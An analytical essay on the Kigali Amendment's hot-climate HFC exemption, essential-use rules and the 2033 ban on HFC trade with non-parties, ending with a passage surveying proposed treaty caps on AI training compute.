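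Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens (2026) report in *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* that China, India, Saudi Arabia and others agreed that licensing was important but insisted that any new measures be voluntary. India said that publishing countries' names could be seen as punitive. Their concern about the burden of new measures is reasonable for a country where a few officials keep paper files. It is a weaker argument against naming late reporters, since Article 7 already requires every party to report and a list would add no work for those parties.

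Much of the Canadian proposal was voluntary because a new licensing duty would need an amendment rather than an adjustment, and so would bind only the countries that ratified it. EIA has called for such an amendment, which would make prior consent between exporting and importing countries compulsory.

At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties failed to agree on any decision about licensing, reporting or illegal trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not even agree on additional tools for countries to use voluntarily. They will return to the matter in 2027, a year before the group 2 freeze and two years before group 1's first cut.

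## Exempting hot countries and special uses

A country may use hydrofluorocarbons for purposes where the substitutes work badly. During the Kigali negotiations, the best-known example was air conditioning in very hot countries.

An air conditioner releases heat from a room outdoors, so the refrigerant in its outdoor unit must be hotter than the surrounding air. On a 50°C afternoon, the refrigerant may have to condense at 65°C, compared with 45°C on a mild day. The pressure rises, the compressor needs more power, and the machine delivers less cooling just when people want more. Each refrigerant also has a critical temperature above which it can't condense, and its performance suffers well below that point. The critical temperature is about 96°C for HCFC-22, 78°C for HFC-32 and 71°C for R-410A.

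By that measure, HFC-32 suits hot countries better than the R-410A it replaces. Fire safety is probably the bigger obstacle, because many low-GWP refrigerants are flammable and safety standards limit how much flammable gas a machine may hold. Buildings in hot climates need larger machines, which hold more gas.

### The hot-country exemption step by step

Middle Eastern countries had long argued that the available technology was unsuitable for their climate or untested in it. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth reported in *The amendment text proposed by the US allows HFC exemption* that the United States responded with a draft exemption. The parties put the final terms in Decision XXVIII/2 rather than in the amendment, so later meetings can change them without new ratifications.

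The decision first requires a country to have averaged, over ten consecutive years, at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. A country that had 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2 such months passes with an average of 2.1, even though it fell short in two of the years.

The monthly figure is an average of daily highs across the country's whole territory. If two thirds of a country is a plain at 38°C and one third is mountains at 26°C, its average is 34°C and the month doesn't count. If 90 per cent of the people live on the plain, an average weighted by population would be 36.8°C, and the month would count. Experts recommended a population-weighted measure in April 2016, according to Down To Earth's *Defining High Ambient Temperature crucial to HFC phase-down*. That measure would have been a better guide to where people need air conditioning. Averaging by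 area may also partly explain why India, with its hot plains and high mountains, is not on the list of eligible countries.

That list has 34 countries, and a country that passes the climate test but isn't on it doesn't get the exemption. A country that warms past the threshold will need a new decision from the parties.

The exemption then covers only three types of equipment:

- multi-split air conditioners, which connect several indoor units to one outdoor unit
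- split ducted air conditioners, which send cooled air through ducts
- ducted commercial packaged air conditioners, which have all the machinery in one casing

The ordinary wall-mounted air conditioner with one indoor and one outdoor unit is not on the list. Nor are refrigerators or cars.

A listed country must notify the Secretariat at least a year before its freeze, and again every four years if it wants an extension. It must also report the exempted gas separately, in metric tonnes, on the forms in the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix III*. The forms cover new gas for use within the country. For imports, they cover only bulk gas for servicing the exempted equipment, so the country doesn't report gas that arrives inside a new air conditioner.

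Take the group 1 country with a limit of 2,726,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and suppose that it imports 1,400 tonnes of R-410A and nothing else:

- Total imports: 1,400 × 2,087.5 = 2,922,500, which is over the limit
- Exempted gas, if 150 tonnes go into listed equipment: 150 × 2,087.5 = 313,125
- Consumption that counts: 2,922,500 − 313,125 = 2,609,375, which is under the limit

If only 80 of those 150 tonnes went into listed equipment, the country would have consumed 2,755,500 tonnes and be in breach. But the same cylinder of R-410A can refill a ducted system or a wall unit, and a customs officer can't know which it will be. Someone would have to track the gas to the repair technician, and most quota systems don't track it after import.

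The exemption starts with the freeze and initially lasts four years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), together with outside experts on hot climates, is supposed to assess the alternatives four years after the freeze and every four years after that. It can recommend adding or removing equipment types. The parties can then extend the exemption by up to four years at a time.

Under the decision, exempted amounts also "are not eligible for funding under the Multilateral Fund" while the exemption lasts. This makes sense because the Fund pays countries to replace HFCs, and an exempted country is putting that off.

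Developing countries' HCFC limit fell steeply in 2025, and a hot country that met it by switching from HCFC-22 to R-410A would have had to convert again later. The decision, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, therefore also defers any review of an HCFC breach in 2025 or 2026 that comes from using HCFC-22 in the three types of air conditioner. To qualify, a country must use the hot-country exemption, keep to its HCFC schedule in other sectors and request the deferral.

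The parties had agreed to consider by 2026 whether to extend this deferral. The Ozone Secretariat's agenda for their November 2026 meeting included neither the deferral nor the exemption itself. By then no country was known to be using the exemption, so the deferral apparently applied to no one.

### Hot countries in group 2

The exemption is separate from the late timetable for group 2, which applies automatically and delays limits on every HFC use. The exemption covers only three kinds of machine, and a country must request it. A country can have both, and the nine group 2 countries on the list could use the exemption starting in 2028.

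The nine countries must give notice by 1 January 2027 if they intend to use the high ambient temperature (HAT) exemption. Iran, Iraq and Qatar would have to ratify the amendment first. In late May 2026, the Ozone Secretariat's public register, *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption*, listed no notices from any of them.

A country could still give notice close to the deadline, but that wouldn't prove it needs the exemption. Group 2's baseline years end on 31 December 2026, one day before the deadline, so governments have to decide before they know their limits. A cautious government could sensibly give notice and withdraw it later.

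Group 1 had the same problem. Its notices were due by 1 January 2023, just after its baseline years ended, but countries didn't have to report their 2022 data until that September. Mali, which later went far over its limit, is on the list of 34 but not on the register. The Central African Republic and Mauritania ratified only in 2025, after the deadline. IIR describes the exemption as open to them on request, but the decision sets no separate deadline for countries that join late.

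### Eight notices and eight withdrawals

Eight of the 25 eligible countries in group 1 gave notice. All eight later withdrew:

| Country | Withdrew | Reason in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Gambia | 18 July 2024 | None |
| Benin | 15 August 2024 | Preparing its national HFC plan showed that it would not need the exemption |
| Senegal | 6 September 2024 | It wanted funding to carry out its national plan |
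| Chad | 23 September 2024 | None |
| Nigeria | 24 October 2024 | It had considered what the exemption meant for approval of its plan |
| Egypt | 6 December 2024 | None |
| Eritrea | 1 August 2025 | None, except that it would not use the exemption under its HFC plan |
| Guinea-Bissau | 12 September 2025 | None |

Senegal's reason is the funding rule. Nigeria's wording suggests the same reason, because the Fund pays once it has approved a plan. The sums matter to small economies. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries by October 2026, worth US$174.5 million in total, or about $1.9 million per country.

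The rule bars funding only for the exempted gas, so Senegal could in principle have claimed an exemption for some of its air conditioners and funding for everything else. But it would have had to show which tonnes of gas were exempt and which were not, which would have been difficult because cylinders are hard to trace.

Benin's reason is different, and it allows another explanation for the withdrawals, that suitable equipment had become available. The Secretariat reports that the development and use of lower-GWP alternatives have accelerated. The first withdrawal also came in July 2024, the same month TEAP's working group presented its review of the alternatives. But the review found smaller air conditioners spreading, while the exemption covers systems larger and more complicated than a wall unit. None of the eight countries mentions better equipment in the register.

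Benin may have found that its limit, like many in group 1, was above what it consumed. A country below its limit gains nothing by exempting part of its consumption.

Better equipment and loose limits can both explain why a country didn't need the exemption, but not why it formally gave the exemption up. A country has little reason to give up an unneeded exemption unless keeping it has a drawback, and the only obvious drawback was the loss of funding. The most likely explanation is that most of the eight gave notice as a precaution, then dropped the exemption when it complicated their funding. This is an inference, since only three of them have reasons on record.

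The United Arab Emirates could be a better test. It is on the list but receives no money from the Fund, so it would lose no funding by claiming the exemption. If it doesn't claim the exemption either, that would be decent evidence that hot countries can manage without one.

The hot-country exemption may have been worth including even though no country has used it. In a paper written before the Kigali meeting, the American think tank C2ES (2016) argued that parties had felt able to set strict schedules for older substances because they could exempt uses without alternatives. By that reasoning, the hot-country exemption made the 2016 limits acceptable to governments that feared them, and it has so far done the climate no harm. However, nobody can show that those governments would have refused to agree without it.

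### Essential and critical uses

The Protocol already had two kinds of exemption for older substances, and Decision XXVIII/2 keeps the hot-country exemption separate from both. An essential-use exemption lets a country keep making or importing a substance after its phase-out if there is no feasible alternative and the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. Critical-use exemptions apply to the pesticide methyl bromide where losing it would seriously disrupt a market. In both cases a government nominates a quantity, TEAP evaluates the request and the parties decide. Countries must cite the decision that approved each exempted use on the Ozone Secretariat's reporting form.

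Applicants for an essential use must also show that existing stocks and recycled material can't meet the need. Experts who reviewed nominations for halons, the fire-fighting gases, in 1993 and 1994 found that none could meet this requirement, according to slides the Ozone Secretariat (2026) posted for the July 2026 meeting.

Even a very narrow exemption can be hard to end. In 1999 the parties removed a test for oil and grease in water from the general exemption for laboratories. They later gave developing countries until the end of 2014 to stop using ozone-depleting substances for the test. According to a draft decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, China was still asking in 2016 for an essential-use exemption for laboratory work in 2017.

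Critical uses of methyl bromide have dwindled. TEAP (2024) devoted a separate volume to that year's critical-use nominations, but none of the four volumes listed in TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) covers such nominations.

The parties can exempt essential, critical or other agreed uses of HFCs, but they have not yet settled how. In 2029 they will consider mechanisms for doing so, including exemptions that last several years. A multi-year exemption would let a medicine manufacturer plan ahead, but it could also commit the parties to a quantity of HFCs that is no longer needed.

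Asthma inhalers and aircraft fire suppression are the most likely candidates for exemption. New inhaler propellants have to meet strict safety standards, and progress on them is hard to follow from outside. The parties invited countries that make inhalers to report their progress voluntarily, but by April 2026 only the European Union, its members and the United States had done so, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Open-ended* (2026).

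These uses may not need an exemption, because HFC limits never fall to zero and a government can reserve part of what remains. In the group 1 example, the final limit is 545,300 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If inhalers took 20 tonnes of HFC-134a a year, equal to 28,600 tonnes of CO2, they would use about 5 per cent of that limit. The greater danger for patients may be that producers stop making medical-grade gas as the rest of the market shrinks, and an exemption wouldn't oblige them to continue.

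Aircraft are serviced all over the world, and TEAP's fire experts think most countries, if not all, will be unable to work out their own annual halon needs for civil aviation. They have suggested that the parties consider changing the essential-use process for halons. If the parties use the old process for HFCs in 2029, they may face the same problem.

### Tests of a sound exemption

A country should have to give something up to claim an exemption, so that it has a reason to find out whether it needs one. The funding rule seems to have given group 1 countries that reason. But rich countries lose nothing under it, and it could deter a poor country that needs an exemption. A duty to publish and carry out a plan for replacing the exempted gas would apply to rich and poor countries alike.

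Officials also need to be able to check the exempt use with the records they have. Exempting a type of air conditioner makes sense to an engineer, but a customs officer can't tell from a cylinder which equipment the gas will go into. This kind of exemption needs sales records that trace the gas to the technician.

An exemption should be timed so that governments know their baselines before they must decide whether to claim it, and experts report before it runs out. For group 1 countries, the first four-year term ends in December 2027, but TEAP's first assessment is not due until 2028, and the parties may wait until the following year to decide on an extension. The decision calls for a quick renewal process, but a country relying on the exemption could still spend much of 2028 unsure whether its gas was exempt.

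The old essential-use test, which allowed exemptions for new gas only when existing stocks, including recycled gas, couldn't meet the need, is worth keeping for HFCs. Reclaimed gas doesn't count towards a country's consumption, so a country that can service its air conditioners with reclaimed gas doesn't need an exemption for new gas.

Finally, an exemption needs a maximum quantity. Essential-use exemptions have one, but the hot-country exemption doesn't. A country that was rapidly adding ducted air conditioning in its cities could claim more exempt gas every year and still report that it was within its limit.

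## Banning trade with countries outside the agreement

The limits, licences and exemptions apply only to countries that have ratified the Kigali Amendment. From 1 January 2033, these countries must also stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it. The amendment adds two paragraphs to Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, one banning imports of HFCs (the Annex F gases) from non-parties and the other banning exports to them.

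The bans needed 70 ratifications to take effect, compared with 20 for the rest of the amendment, according to the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The European Union's own ratification doesn't count in addition to its members'. The amendment had 176 ratifications by mid-November 2026, far more than the bans required. The parties can't change Article 4 by adjustment, so moving the bans' start date would take another amendment.

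### Who counts as an outsider

Nearly every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, so a ban on trade with countries outside it would affect almost no country. Article 4(9) therefore defines non-parties separately for each substance. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, includes as a non-party any state that has not agreed to "the control measures in effect for that substance". Kazakhstan is thus a non-party for trade in HFCs, although it is a party for trade in HCFCs.

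Some countries got extra time under an older ban because of the words "in effect". Parties had to stop trading HCFCs with non-parties in 2004, but developing countries had no HCFC limits in effect until their freeze in 2013. The US Environmental Protection Agency updated its HCFC trade rules for this reason in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014). No country will get extra time for HFCs this way, because all four Kigali timetables will have started by 2033.

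Despite the ban, Article 4(8) allows trade with a non-party if a Meeting of the Parties finds that the country fully complies with the limits and with Article 4 itself, and if the country has reported data to show this. To comply with Article 4, the country would also have to refuse HFC trade with other non-parties.

The parties have used this exception for older substances. The Ozone Secretariat lists decisions on Colombia (in 1992), on Tajikistan, on Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and on a group of seven countries that included Bolivia and Kenya. These countries were hardly opponents of the treaty, so the exception probably served mostly countries that were slow to ratify. A government would have little reason to rely on the exception permanently, because it would take on the duties of membership without receiving the funding.

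### How exports to non-parties count

Under the 1987 treaty, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their consumption from 1993 onward. If a country makes 1,000 tonnes and exports 200 to a non-party, its consumption is 1,000 tonnes instead of 800. The rule's wording appears in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), and the Kigali Amendment did not change it.

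This rule mattered more in 1987, because the original version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* banned exports to non-parties only for developing countries. A developed country could keep selling CFCs to non-parties, but those sales counted against its own consumption limit. The parties later extended the export ban to all members, so the rule now matters mainly when a member exports despite the ban.

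The formula may have a gap for HFCs. The broad definition of a non-party applies only "for the purposes of this Article", meaning Article 4, while the formula is in Article 3. Under a literal reading of Article 3, Kazakhstan counts as a party because it belongs to the Protocol. Until the end of 2032, a country could then subtract the HFCs it sells to Kazakhstan from its consumption. Those HFCs would count toward the seller's production limit but not toward any country's consumption limit.

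Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using controlled gases. Parties may not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting plants that would help produce these gases. Technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the gases is exempt. These duties also don't apply to HFCs until 2033, so before then Article 4 doesn't stop a government from subsidising an HFC plant in a country without HFC limits.

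### No ban on products that contain HFCs

For CFCs and several other older substances, Article 4 requires the parties to list products containing them and ban imports of those products from non-parties. The Kigali Amendment has no such requirement, so its ban covers gas in cylinders and tanks but not gas already inside an air conditioner.

Suppose a non-party with its own HFC factory fills a million air conditioners with a kilogram of R-410A each and sells them to parties. The sale is lawful and moves 1,000 tonnes of gas, or about 2.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, across the border. The treaty doesn't count gas in finished products as an import, so the sale doesn't raise the buyers' consumption under the treaty.

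Only a country that can get HFCs in bulk can use this route. China, by far the largest producer, is a party, so most non-parties without their own HFC factory would struggle to find a supplier after 2033. They could still buy air conditioners filled in China, but not the gas to repair them. They could also keep importing asthma inhalers, so the gap helps patients.

The parties have dealt with some products in other ways. In 2023, African countries led by Ghana asked certain governments to ban exports of cooling equipment that doesn't meet those governments' own domestic rules. Ghana had received nearly 3 million used fridges since 2005, most of them before it banned second-hand imports in 2013. The parties' decision recognised that both exporters and importers need to act, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Montreal Protocol Parties Agree to Enhanced Anti-Dumping Actions*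 (2023). This kind of measure protects buyers from old equipment, whether or not the seller's country has ratified Kigali.

The original treaty planned to go further and ban products made with a controlled substance even if they didn't contain it, which could have covered circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. The economist Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the parties never adopted this ban because experts found it impractical. A customs officer can test the gas in a fridge but can't tell by looking at a clean circuit board which solvent the factory used.

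### Preventing relocation and deterring free riders

Barrett distinguishes two purposes of trade restrictions in an environmental treaty. They can prevent leakage, the shift of production to countries without limits. They can also deter free riding, where a country benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own.

A border charge can be enough to prevent leakage. If it matches the extra cost that the treaty imposes on members' factories, a company gains nothing by moving to a non-party. But the non-party's government can still avoid making cuts at home. To persuade that government to join, a trade restriction has to leave it worse off than joining would. Such a restriction can be crude and, ideally, members never have to use it.

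The HFC ban can serve both purposes, but it's much better suited to deterring free riders. The group 1 country from the earlier examples makes no HFCs. As a member, it may consume 2,453,850 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2033. If it stays out, it can't lawfully buy any bulk HFCs from members, so it faces something close to an immediate phase-out, which is stricter than the limit it would have as a member. A country with its own HFC factory would lose much less by staying out.

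### A model of the decision to join

A simple model based on Barrett's reasoning shows when the threat works. Suppose that complying with the treaty costs a country 4, after subtracting any benefit to itself, and that losing all trade in the banned goods would cost it 10. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, its choices are:

- Join: cost of 4
- Stay out: cost of 10 × *s*

The country joins when 10 × *s* is greater than 4, which means that members account for more than 40 per cent of its trade. If they account for 30 per cent, the country loses 3 from being excluded and stays out, but at 50 per cent it would lose 5, so it joins.

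The same countries can therefore end up all outside the agreement or all inside it. If nobody has joined, a country loses nothing by staying out and 4 by joining, so nobody wants to go first. If everyone has joined, a country that left would gain 4 and lose 10, so nobody wants to leave. The threat of a trade ban can keep a large group together, but it can't get one started when no country has joined.

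That takes a first group with its own reasons to join. Imagine five blocs that each do a quarter of their trade with each of the other four:

| Bloc | Cost of joining | Blocs already in | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 (a gain) | None | 0 |
| B | 2 | A | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | A, B | 5 |
| D | 6 | A, B, C | 7.5 |
| E | 8 | A, B, C, D | 10 |

Bloc A joins because it gains from the treaty anyway, and joining then costs each of the others less than staying out. If joining instead cost A 1 unit, none of the five would join, even though the other four's costs would be unchanged.

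The model leaves out an important cost, which is that a country that joins loses its own trade with those still outside. With this loss included, joining costs 4 + 10 × (1 − *s*), and the threshold rises from 40 to 70 per cent. In the table, B would pay 2 for compliance and lose 7.5 in trade with C, D and E, so it would stay out and A would be the only member.

Kigali avoided this problem by delaying the ban. Early members could keep trading with every country until at least 2033, and the ban could not start until 70 countries had ratified. By then almost every country may have joined. If members' 92 per cent share of the world's population is a rough guide to their share of trade, staying out would cost a country 9.2 in the model, compared with 4.8 for joining.

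A drawback of the delay is that a government can avoid HFC limits by waiting to ratify. Ratification takes effect after 90 days, so a country could deposit its ratification on 3 October 2032, avoid all the earlier limits and never face the trade ban.

The threat also has to be credible. A ban hurts members' exporters as well as the country outside, and Barrett argues that harsher punishments are usually less credible. He thinks the Montreal Protocol's ban was credible because members gained from preventing leakage. Credibility also depends on the size of the target. Cutting off a few small buyers costs Chinese producers little. If China had stayed out, importers would have had to give up their largest supplier to enforce the ban, and many would probably have looked for a way around it.

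### The record of the CFC ban

Under the 1987 treaty, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties by 1 January 1990. Barrett calls this kind of restriction the main incentive for countries to join and comply, and says the threat was enough. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, also calls the restrictions a significant incentive. It notes that few companies, only 15 by one count, made ozone-depleting substances, which would have made members' supplies fairly easy to control.

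Neither work tests this claim against what countries would have done without the ban, and the timing suggests that money played a larger role. The threat of a trade ban was in the treaty from the start, but China joined only in 1991 and India in 1992. Before either joined, the parties agreed in London in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. The Stimson Center calls this commitment critical to getting more countries to sign and says the fund helped attract China.

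The money might not have been enough without the ban, but the ban alone doesn't seem to have been enough for two countries with huge home markets.

### Kazakhstan and the HCFC ban

Kazakhstan is a rare example of a country that faced one of these bans. It had joined the Protocol in 1998 but not the Copenhagen Amendment, which limited HCFCs. By 2010 it was the only developed-country party in that position. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/17*, the parties said not having joined the amendment prevented Kazakhstan from trading HCFCs with them, and urged it to ratify the amendment.

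The parties also acted against an exporter, South Korea. It had exported 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a developed country outside the Copenhagen Amendment, almost certainly Kazakhstan. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16*, the parties found South Korea in breach and noted that it had taken steps to stop such exports. Barrett's 2008 statement that the Protocol's trade restrictions "have not been imposed" is therefore too strong if applied to the whole record.

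Kazakhstan joined the Copenhagen Amendment in June 2011, within a year of the parties' appeal. That fits the theory, but the HCFC ban had been in force since 2004, so the pressure took seven years to work. Kazakhstan did not ratify the Beijing Amendment, which was also required for HCFC trade, until September 2014.

Some banned trade seems to have continued in the meantime. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/13* gives Kazakhstan's HCFC consumption in ODP-tonnes (tonnes multiplied by each gas's ozone-depleting potential). Kazakhstan's annual limit was 9.9 ODP-tonnes.

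| Year | HCFC consumption, ODP-tonnes | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 90.75 | 9.2 |
| 2012 | 21.36 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 83.32 | 8.4 |

Kazakhstan's HCFC consumption in 2011 was 1,650 tonnes if all of it was HCFC-22, about 45 times what South Korea had sent in 2008. Other suppliers were evidently still selling HCFCs to Kazakhstan, which had not met the conditions for trade in them.

Joining didn't bring Kazakhstan into compliance either. In 2014 the parties warned that they might cut off its HCFC supply under Article 4 if it did not return to its limits. It exceeded them again in 2015 and 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/14*. Barrett had argued that trade restrictions must also apply to members that break the rules, because otherwise a country can join to escape the ban and then ignore the limits. The treaty allows the parties to restrict trade with such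 members, as they later did with North Korea, but they gave Kazakhstan warnings and time to comply.

The experience also did not lead Kazakhstan to join the Kigali Amendment quickly. The Ozone Secretariat's country profile lists a ratification date for every earlier amendment but none for Kigali.

### Why countries joined Kigali before the ban

The 176 ratifications came more than six years before the ban on HFC trade applies to anyone. Governments may have ratified early because they expected the ban, but they also had more immediate reasons.

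For developing countries, the strongest incentive to join was probably funding. The Ozone Secretariat told them in its *Briefing Note on Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) that they would have access to financial and technical support once they joined. That money has been available for years, while the trade ban has not yet taken effect.

Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, so funding can't explain why they joined. Many had already decided to cut HFCs at home. Under its 2014 regulation, the European Union reduced its HFC supply by 37 per cent in tonnes and 47 per cent in CO2-equivalent. The United States passed its HFC law in 2020, two years before it ratified Kigali. These governments resemble bloc A in the model, and they brought a large market into the treaty without needing the threat of a trade ban.

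Industry's interests also helped. Barrett points out that the companies making ozone-depleting chemicals were well placed to make the replacements, and that the treaty opened markets for the new products as it closed markets for the old ones. HFC producers that also sell newer refrigerants have a similar reason to support Kigali. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* emphasises that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available and that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. It also credits the trade bans, but mainly for stopping companies from moving to non-parties while still selling to members.

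*Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, an article on antimicrobial resistance, acknowledges some doubt about how much the Protocol as a whole sped up the cuts in ozone-depleting substances. If companies would have switched to substitutes anyway, both the ban and the fund deserve less credit.

One conference paper, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, estimates that membership in Kigali lowered countries' yearly HFC emissions by about 12 per cent of their 1990 level. It compares 40 countries with strict commitments to a weighted average of other countries with similar earlier trends. Using the same method, the paper finds no effect from the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, and it attributes the difference to Kigali's trade restrictions and finance.

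The explanation is much less convincing than the comparison. The paper treats the trade restrictions as in force from 2019, but they don't apply until 2033. The 40 countries are developed, so they don't receive money from the Fund either. EU members were already cutting HFCs under their own law, which could account for much of the result.

The timing is also odd for a treaty effect. The data end in 2022, when most developed countries still had a limit of 90 per cent of baseline, and emissions normally fall long after supply does. The base year may also make the effect look larger than it is. HFC use was low in 1990, and in a country whose emissions had since grown fivefold, 12 per cent of the 1990 level would be only 2.4 per cent of current emissions.

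Funding and available substitutes probably explain most of the ratifications so far better than the ban does. The ban may matter more for the last countries. Algeria, Iran and Iraq could qualify for funding and still haven't joined, so funding alone hasn't persuaded every country. If several of the remaining countries ratify in 2031 or 2032, that would be the best evidence yet that they take the threat of a ban seriously.

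Although 197 parties eventually ratified all of the earlier amendments, it is unclear how much the trade restrictions contributed. The amendments also came with funding, and nobody has tried offering only one of the two.

### Earlier measures in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's Regulation 2024/573 bans HFC trade with countries outside the Kigali Amendment from 1 January 2028, five years before the treaty's own ban begins in 2033. The EU ban also covers products and equipment that contain HFCs or need them to work. A manufacturer in a country outside the amendment could therefore lose its European market for HFC air conditioners, which the treaty's ban does not cover.

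This makes staying out more expensive for countries that export such equipment to Europe, but it puts little pressure on countries that buy their refrigerant and air conditioners from China. The earlier date could still help, because a government that has to prepare for European rules in 2028 has less reason to put off ratification until 2032.

The American law, the AIM Act, bases its trade restrictions on the other country's HFC policies. It divides the permitted HFC supply into allowances, which the United States Code's *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020) defines as limited authorisations to produce or consume the gases. Companies may not transfer production allowances to a country that lacks similar HFC controls or commitments, and after 1 January 2033 they may not export HFCs to such a country either.

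Only the restriction on allowances takes effect before the treaty's ban. The export rule takes effect at the same time as the ban and leaves the Environmental Protection Agency to judge whether a country's controls are similar enough. A country with strict HFC laws that had not ratified Kigali could satisfy the American rule, but it would still need a decision under Article 4(8) before the United States could trade HFCs with it without violating the treaty.

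### Objections from trade law

The trade ban appears to conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's main agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids import and export bans and requires members to treat the same product from different members equally. HFC-134a from Qatar is chemically identical to HFC-134a from China, but starting in 2033 Kigali parties may import only the Chinese product.

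A state that has accepted Article 4 has little basis for objecting when others apply it. The ban is harder to justify when it applies to a WTO member that has not ratified Kigali, such as Kazakhstan, Qatar or Ukraine, because that member agreed to the Protocol's older trade bans but not to this one.

The parties' best defence is Article XX of the GATT. It permits measures to protect life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts production or consumption at home, as Kigali requires. In a 1996 dispute over petrol, a WTO panel accepted that clean air is an exhaustible resource, so a similar argument about the climate would have a good chance of succeeding.

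Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it did. WTO judges found the ban discriminatory in 1998, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. In 2001 they accepted a revised, more flexible version.

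The HFC ban looks better on this point than the original shrimp rule because nearly 200 parties negotiated it together, and Article 4(8) lets a non-party keep trading if it meets the same limits. But a country that complied in full could still wait months for a decision on whether it qualifies, or not get one, because the Meeting of the Parties normally meets once a year and usually decides by consensus.

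No government has challenged the Protocol's older trade bans at the WTO. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the bans are lawful, since nearly all potential complainants had joined the treaty. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* collects similar clauses from other treaties and includes a proposed ban on importing plastics and their ingredients from non-parties.

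The EU's earlier ban is somewhat easier to challenge, because the treaty doesn't require a ban as early as 2028 and never requires one for products. The EU would have to defend the early start and the coverage of products as its own policy. It could argue that HFC-134a does the same damage whether it comes in an air conditioner or a cylinder, which seems a strong reply.

### Objections from fairness

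Critics also object that a trade ban lets a majority force its policy on countries that have refused it. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how harshly to punish it for not complying. He warns that blunt trade restrictions used to support an unfair agreement could provoke a trade war. Poor countries have the most reason to worry, since they may be unable to pay for compliance or withstand the loss of trade.

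The Kigali Amendment addresses this better than a simple tariff would, because developing countries have later limits and can receive money to meet them. All parties had more than sixteen years' notice of the ban. The conference paper on reciprocity recommends the same combination for carbon tariffs, because finance can offset some of the costs that tariffs shift onto poor countries.

The answer is weaker for countries that are not rich but count as developed under the Protocol. Kazakhstan, for example, can't draw on the Multilateral Fund, so for its older obligations it turned to the Global Environment Facility, another international fund, which had approved about $5.7 million by 2017. But in 2014 the parties noted that the Facility had rejected a proposal on methyl bromide and was still at an early stage with one on HCFCs, although Kazakhstan was already over its limits for both.

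The ban also treats a government that has delayed ratifying the same as one that rejects HFC limits. Ukraine, for example, may have had more urgent business during the war. Without a decision under Article 4(8), its hospitals and food warehouses would lose legal access in 2033 to the bulk HFCs they need from members for repairs. The parties could reduce this risk by considering exceptions in 2031 or 2032, before supplies stop.

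## Deciding what a phased AI limit would count

The parties to the Kigali Amendment could set baselines, timetables and trade rules because they had agreed on a unit, tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Officials can count these tonnes and add them up across countries, and more tonnes mean more warming. A phased limit on AI would need an equally good unit. Most published proposals count the FLOP in a single training run, but a treaty could also count chips or measure the abilities of AI models.

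### Proposals to cap training compute

One of the first drafts was Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required safeguards for systems above 10²¹. Governments would have reviewed the ban's threshold at least once a year, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. Their draft has separate rules for training runs and for clusters of chips:

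| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

The ban would start below what developers already do. By mid-2025, there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

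*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a threshold above which every AI model would be audited but not automatically banned. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would set the threshold and carry out the audits. If they found an unacceptable risk, the model's home government would have to pause the model's development. The thresholds in the earlier proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of these would trigger regulation and others a ban, so the ten-thousandfold range overstates the disagreement about where danger begins.

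Other authors focus on enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls to stop runs above a threshold. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that aren't yet good enough, such as meters built into chips.

The newest plan, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), deals with how to relax a cap. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising it. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. As under Kigali, the limit would change in stages, but it would rise when conditions were met instead of falling on fixed dates.

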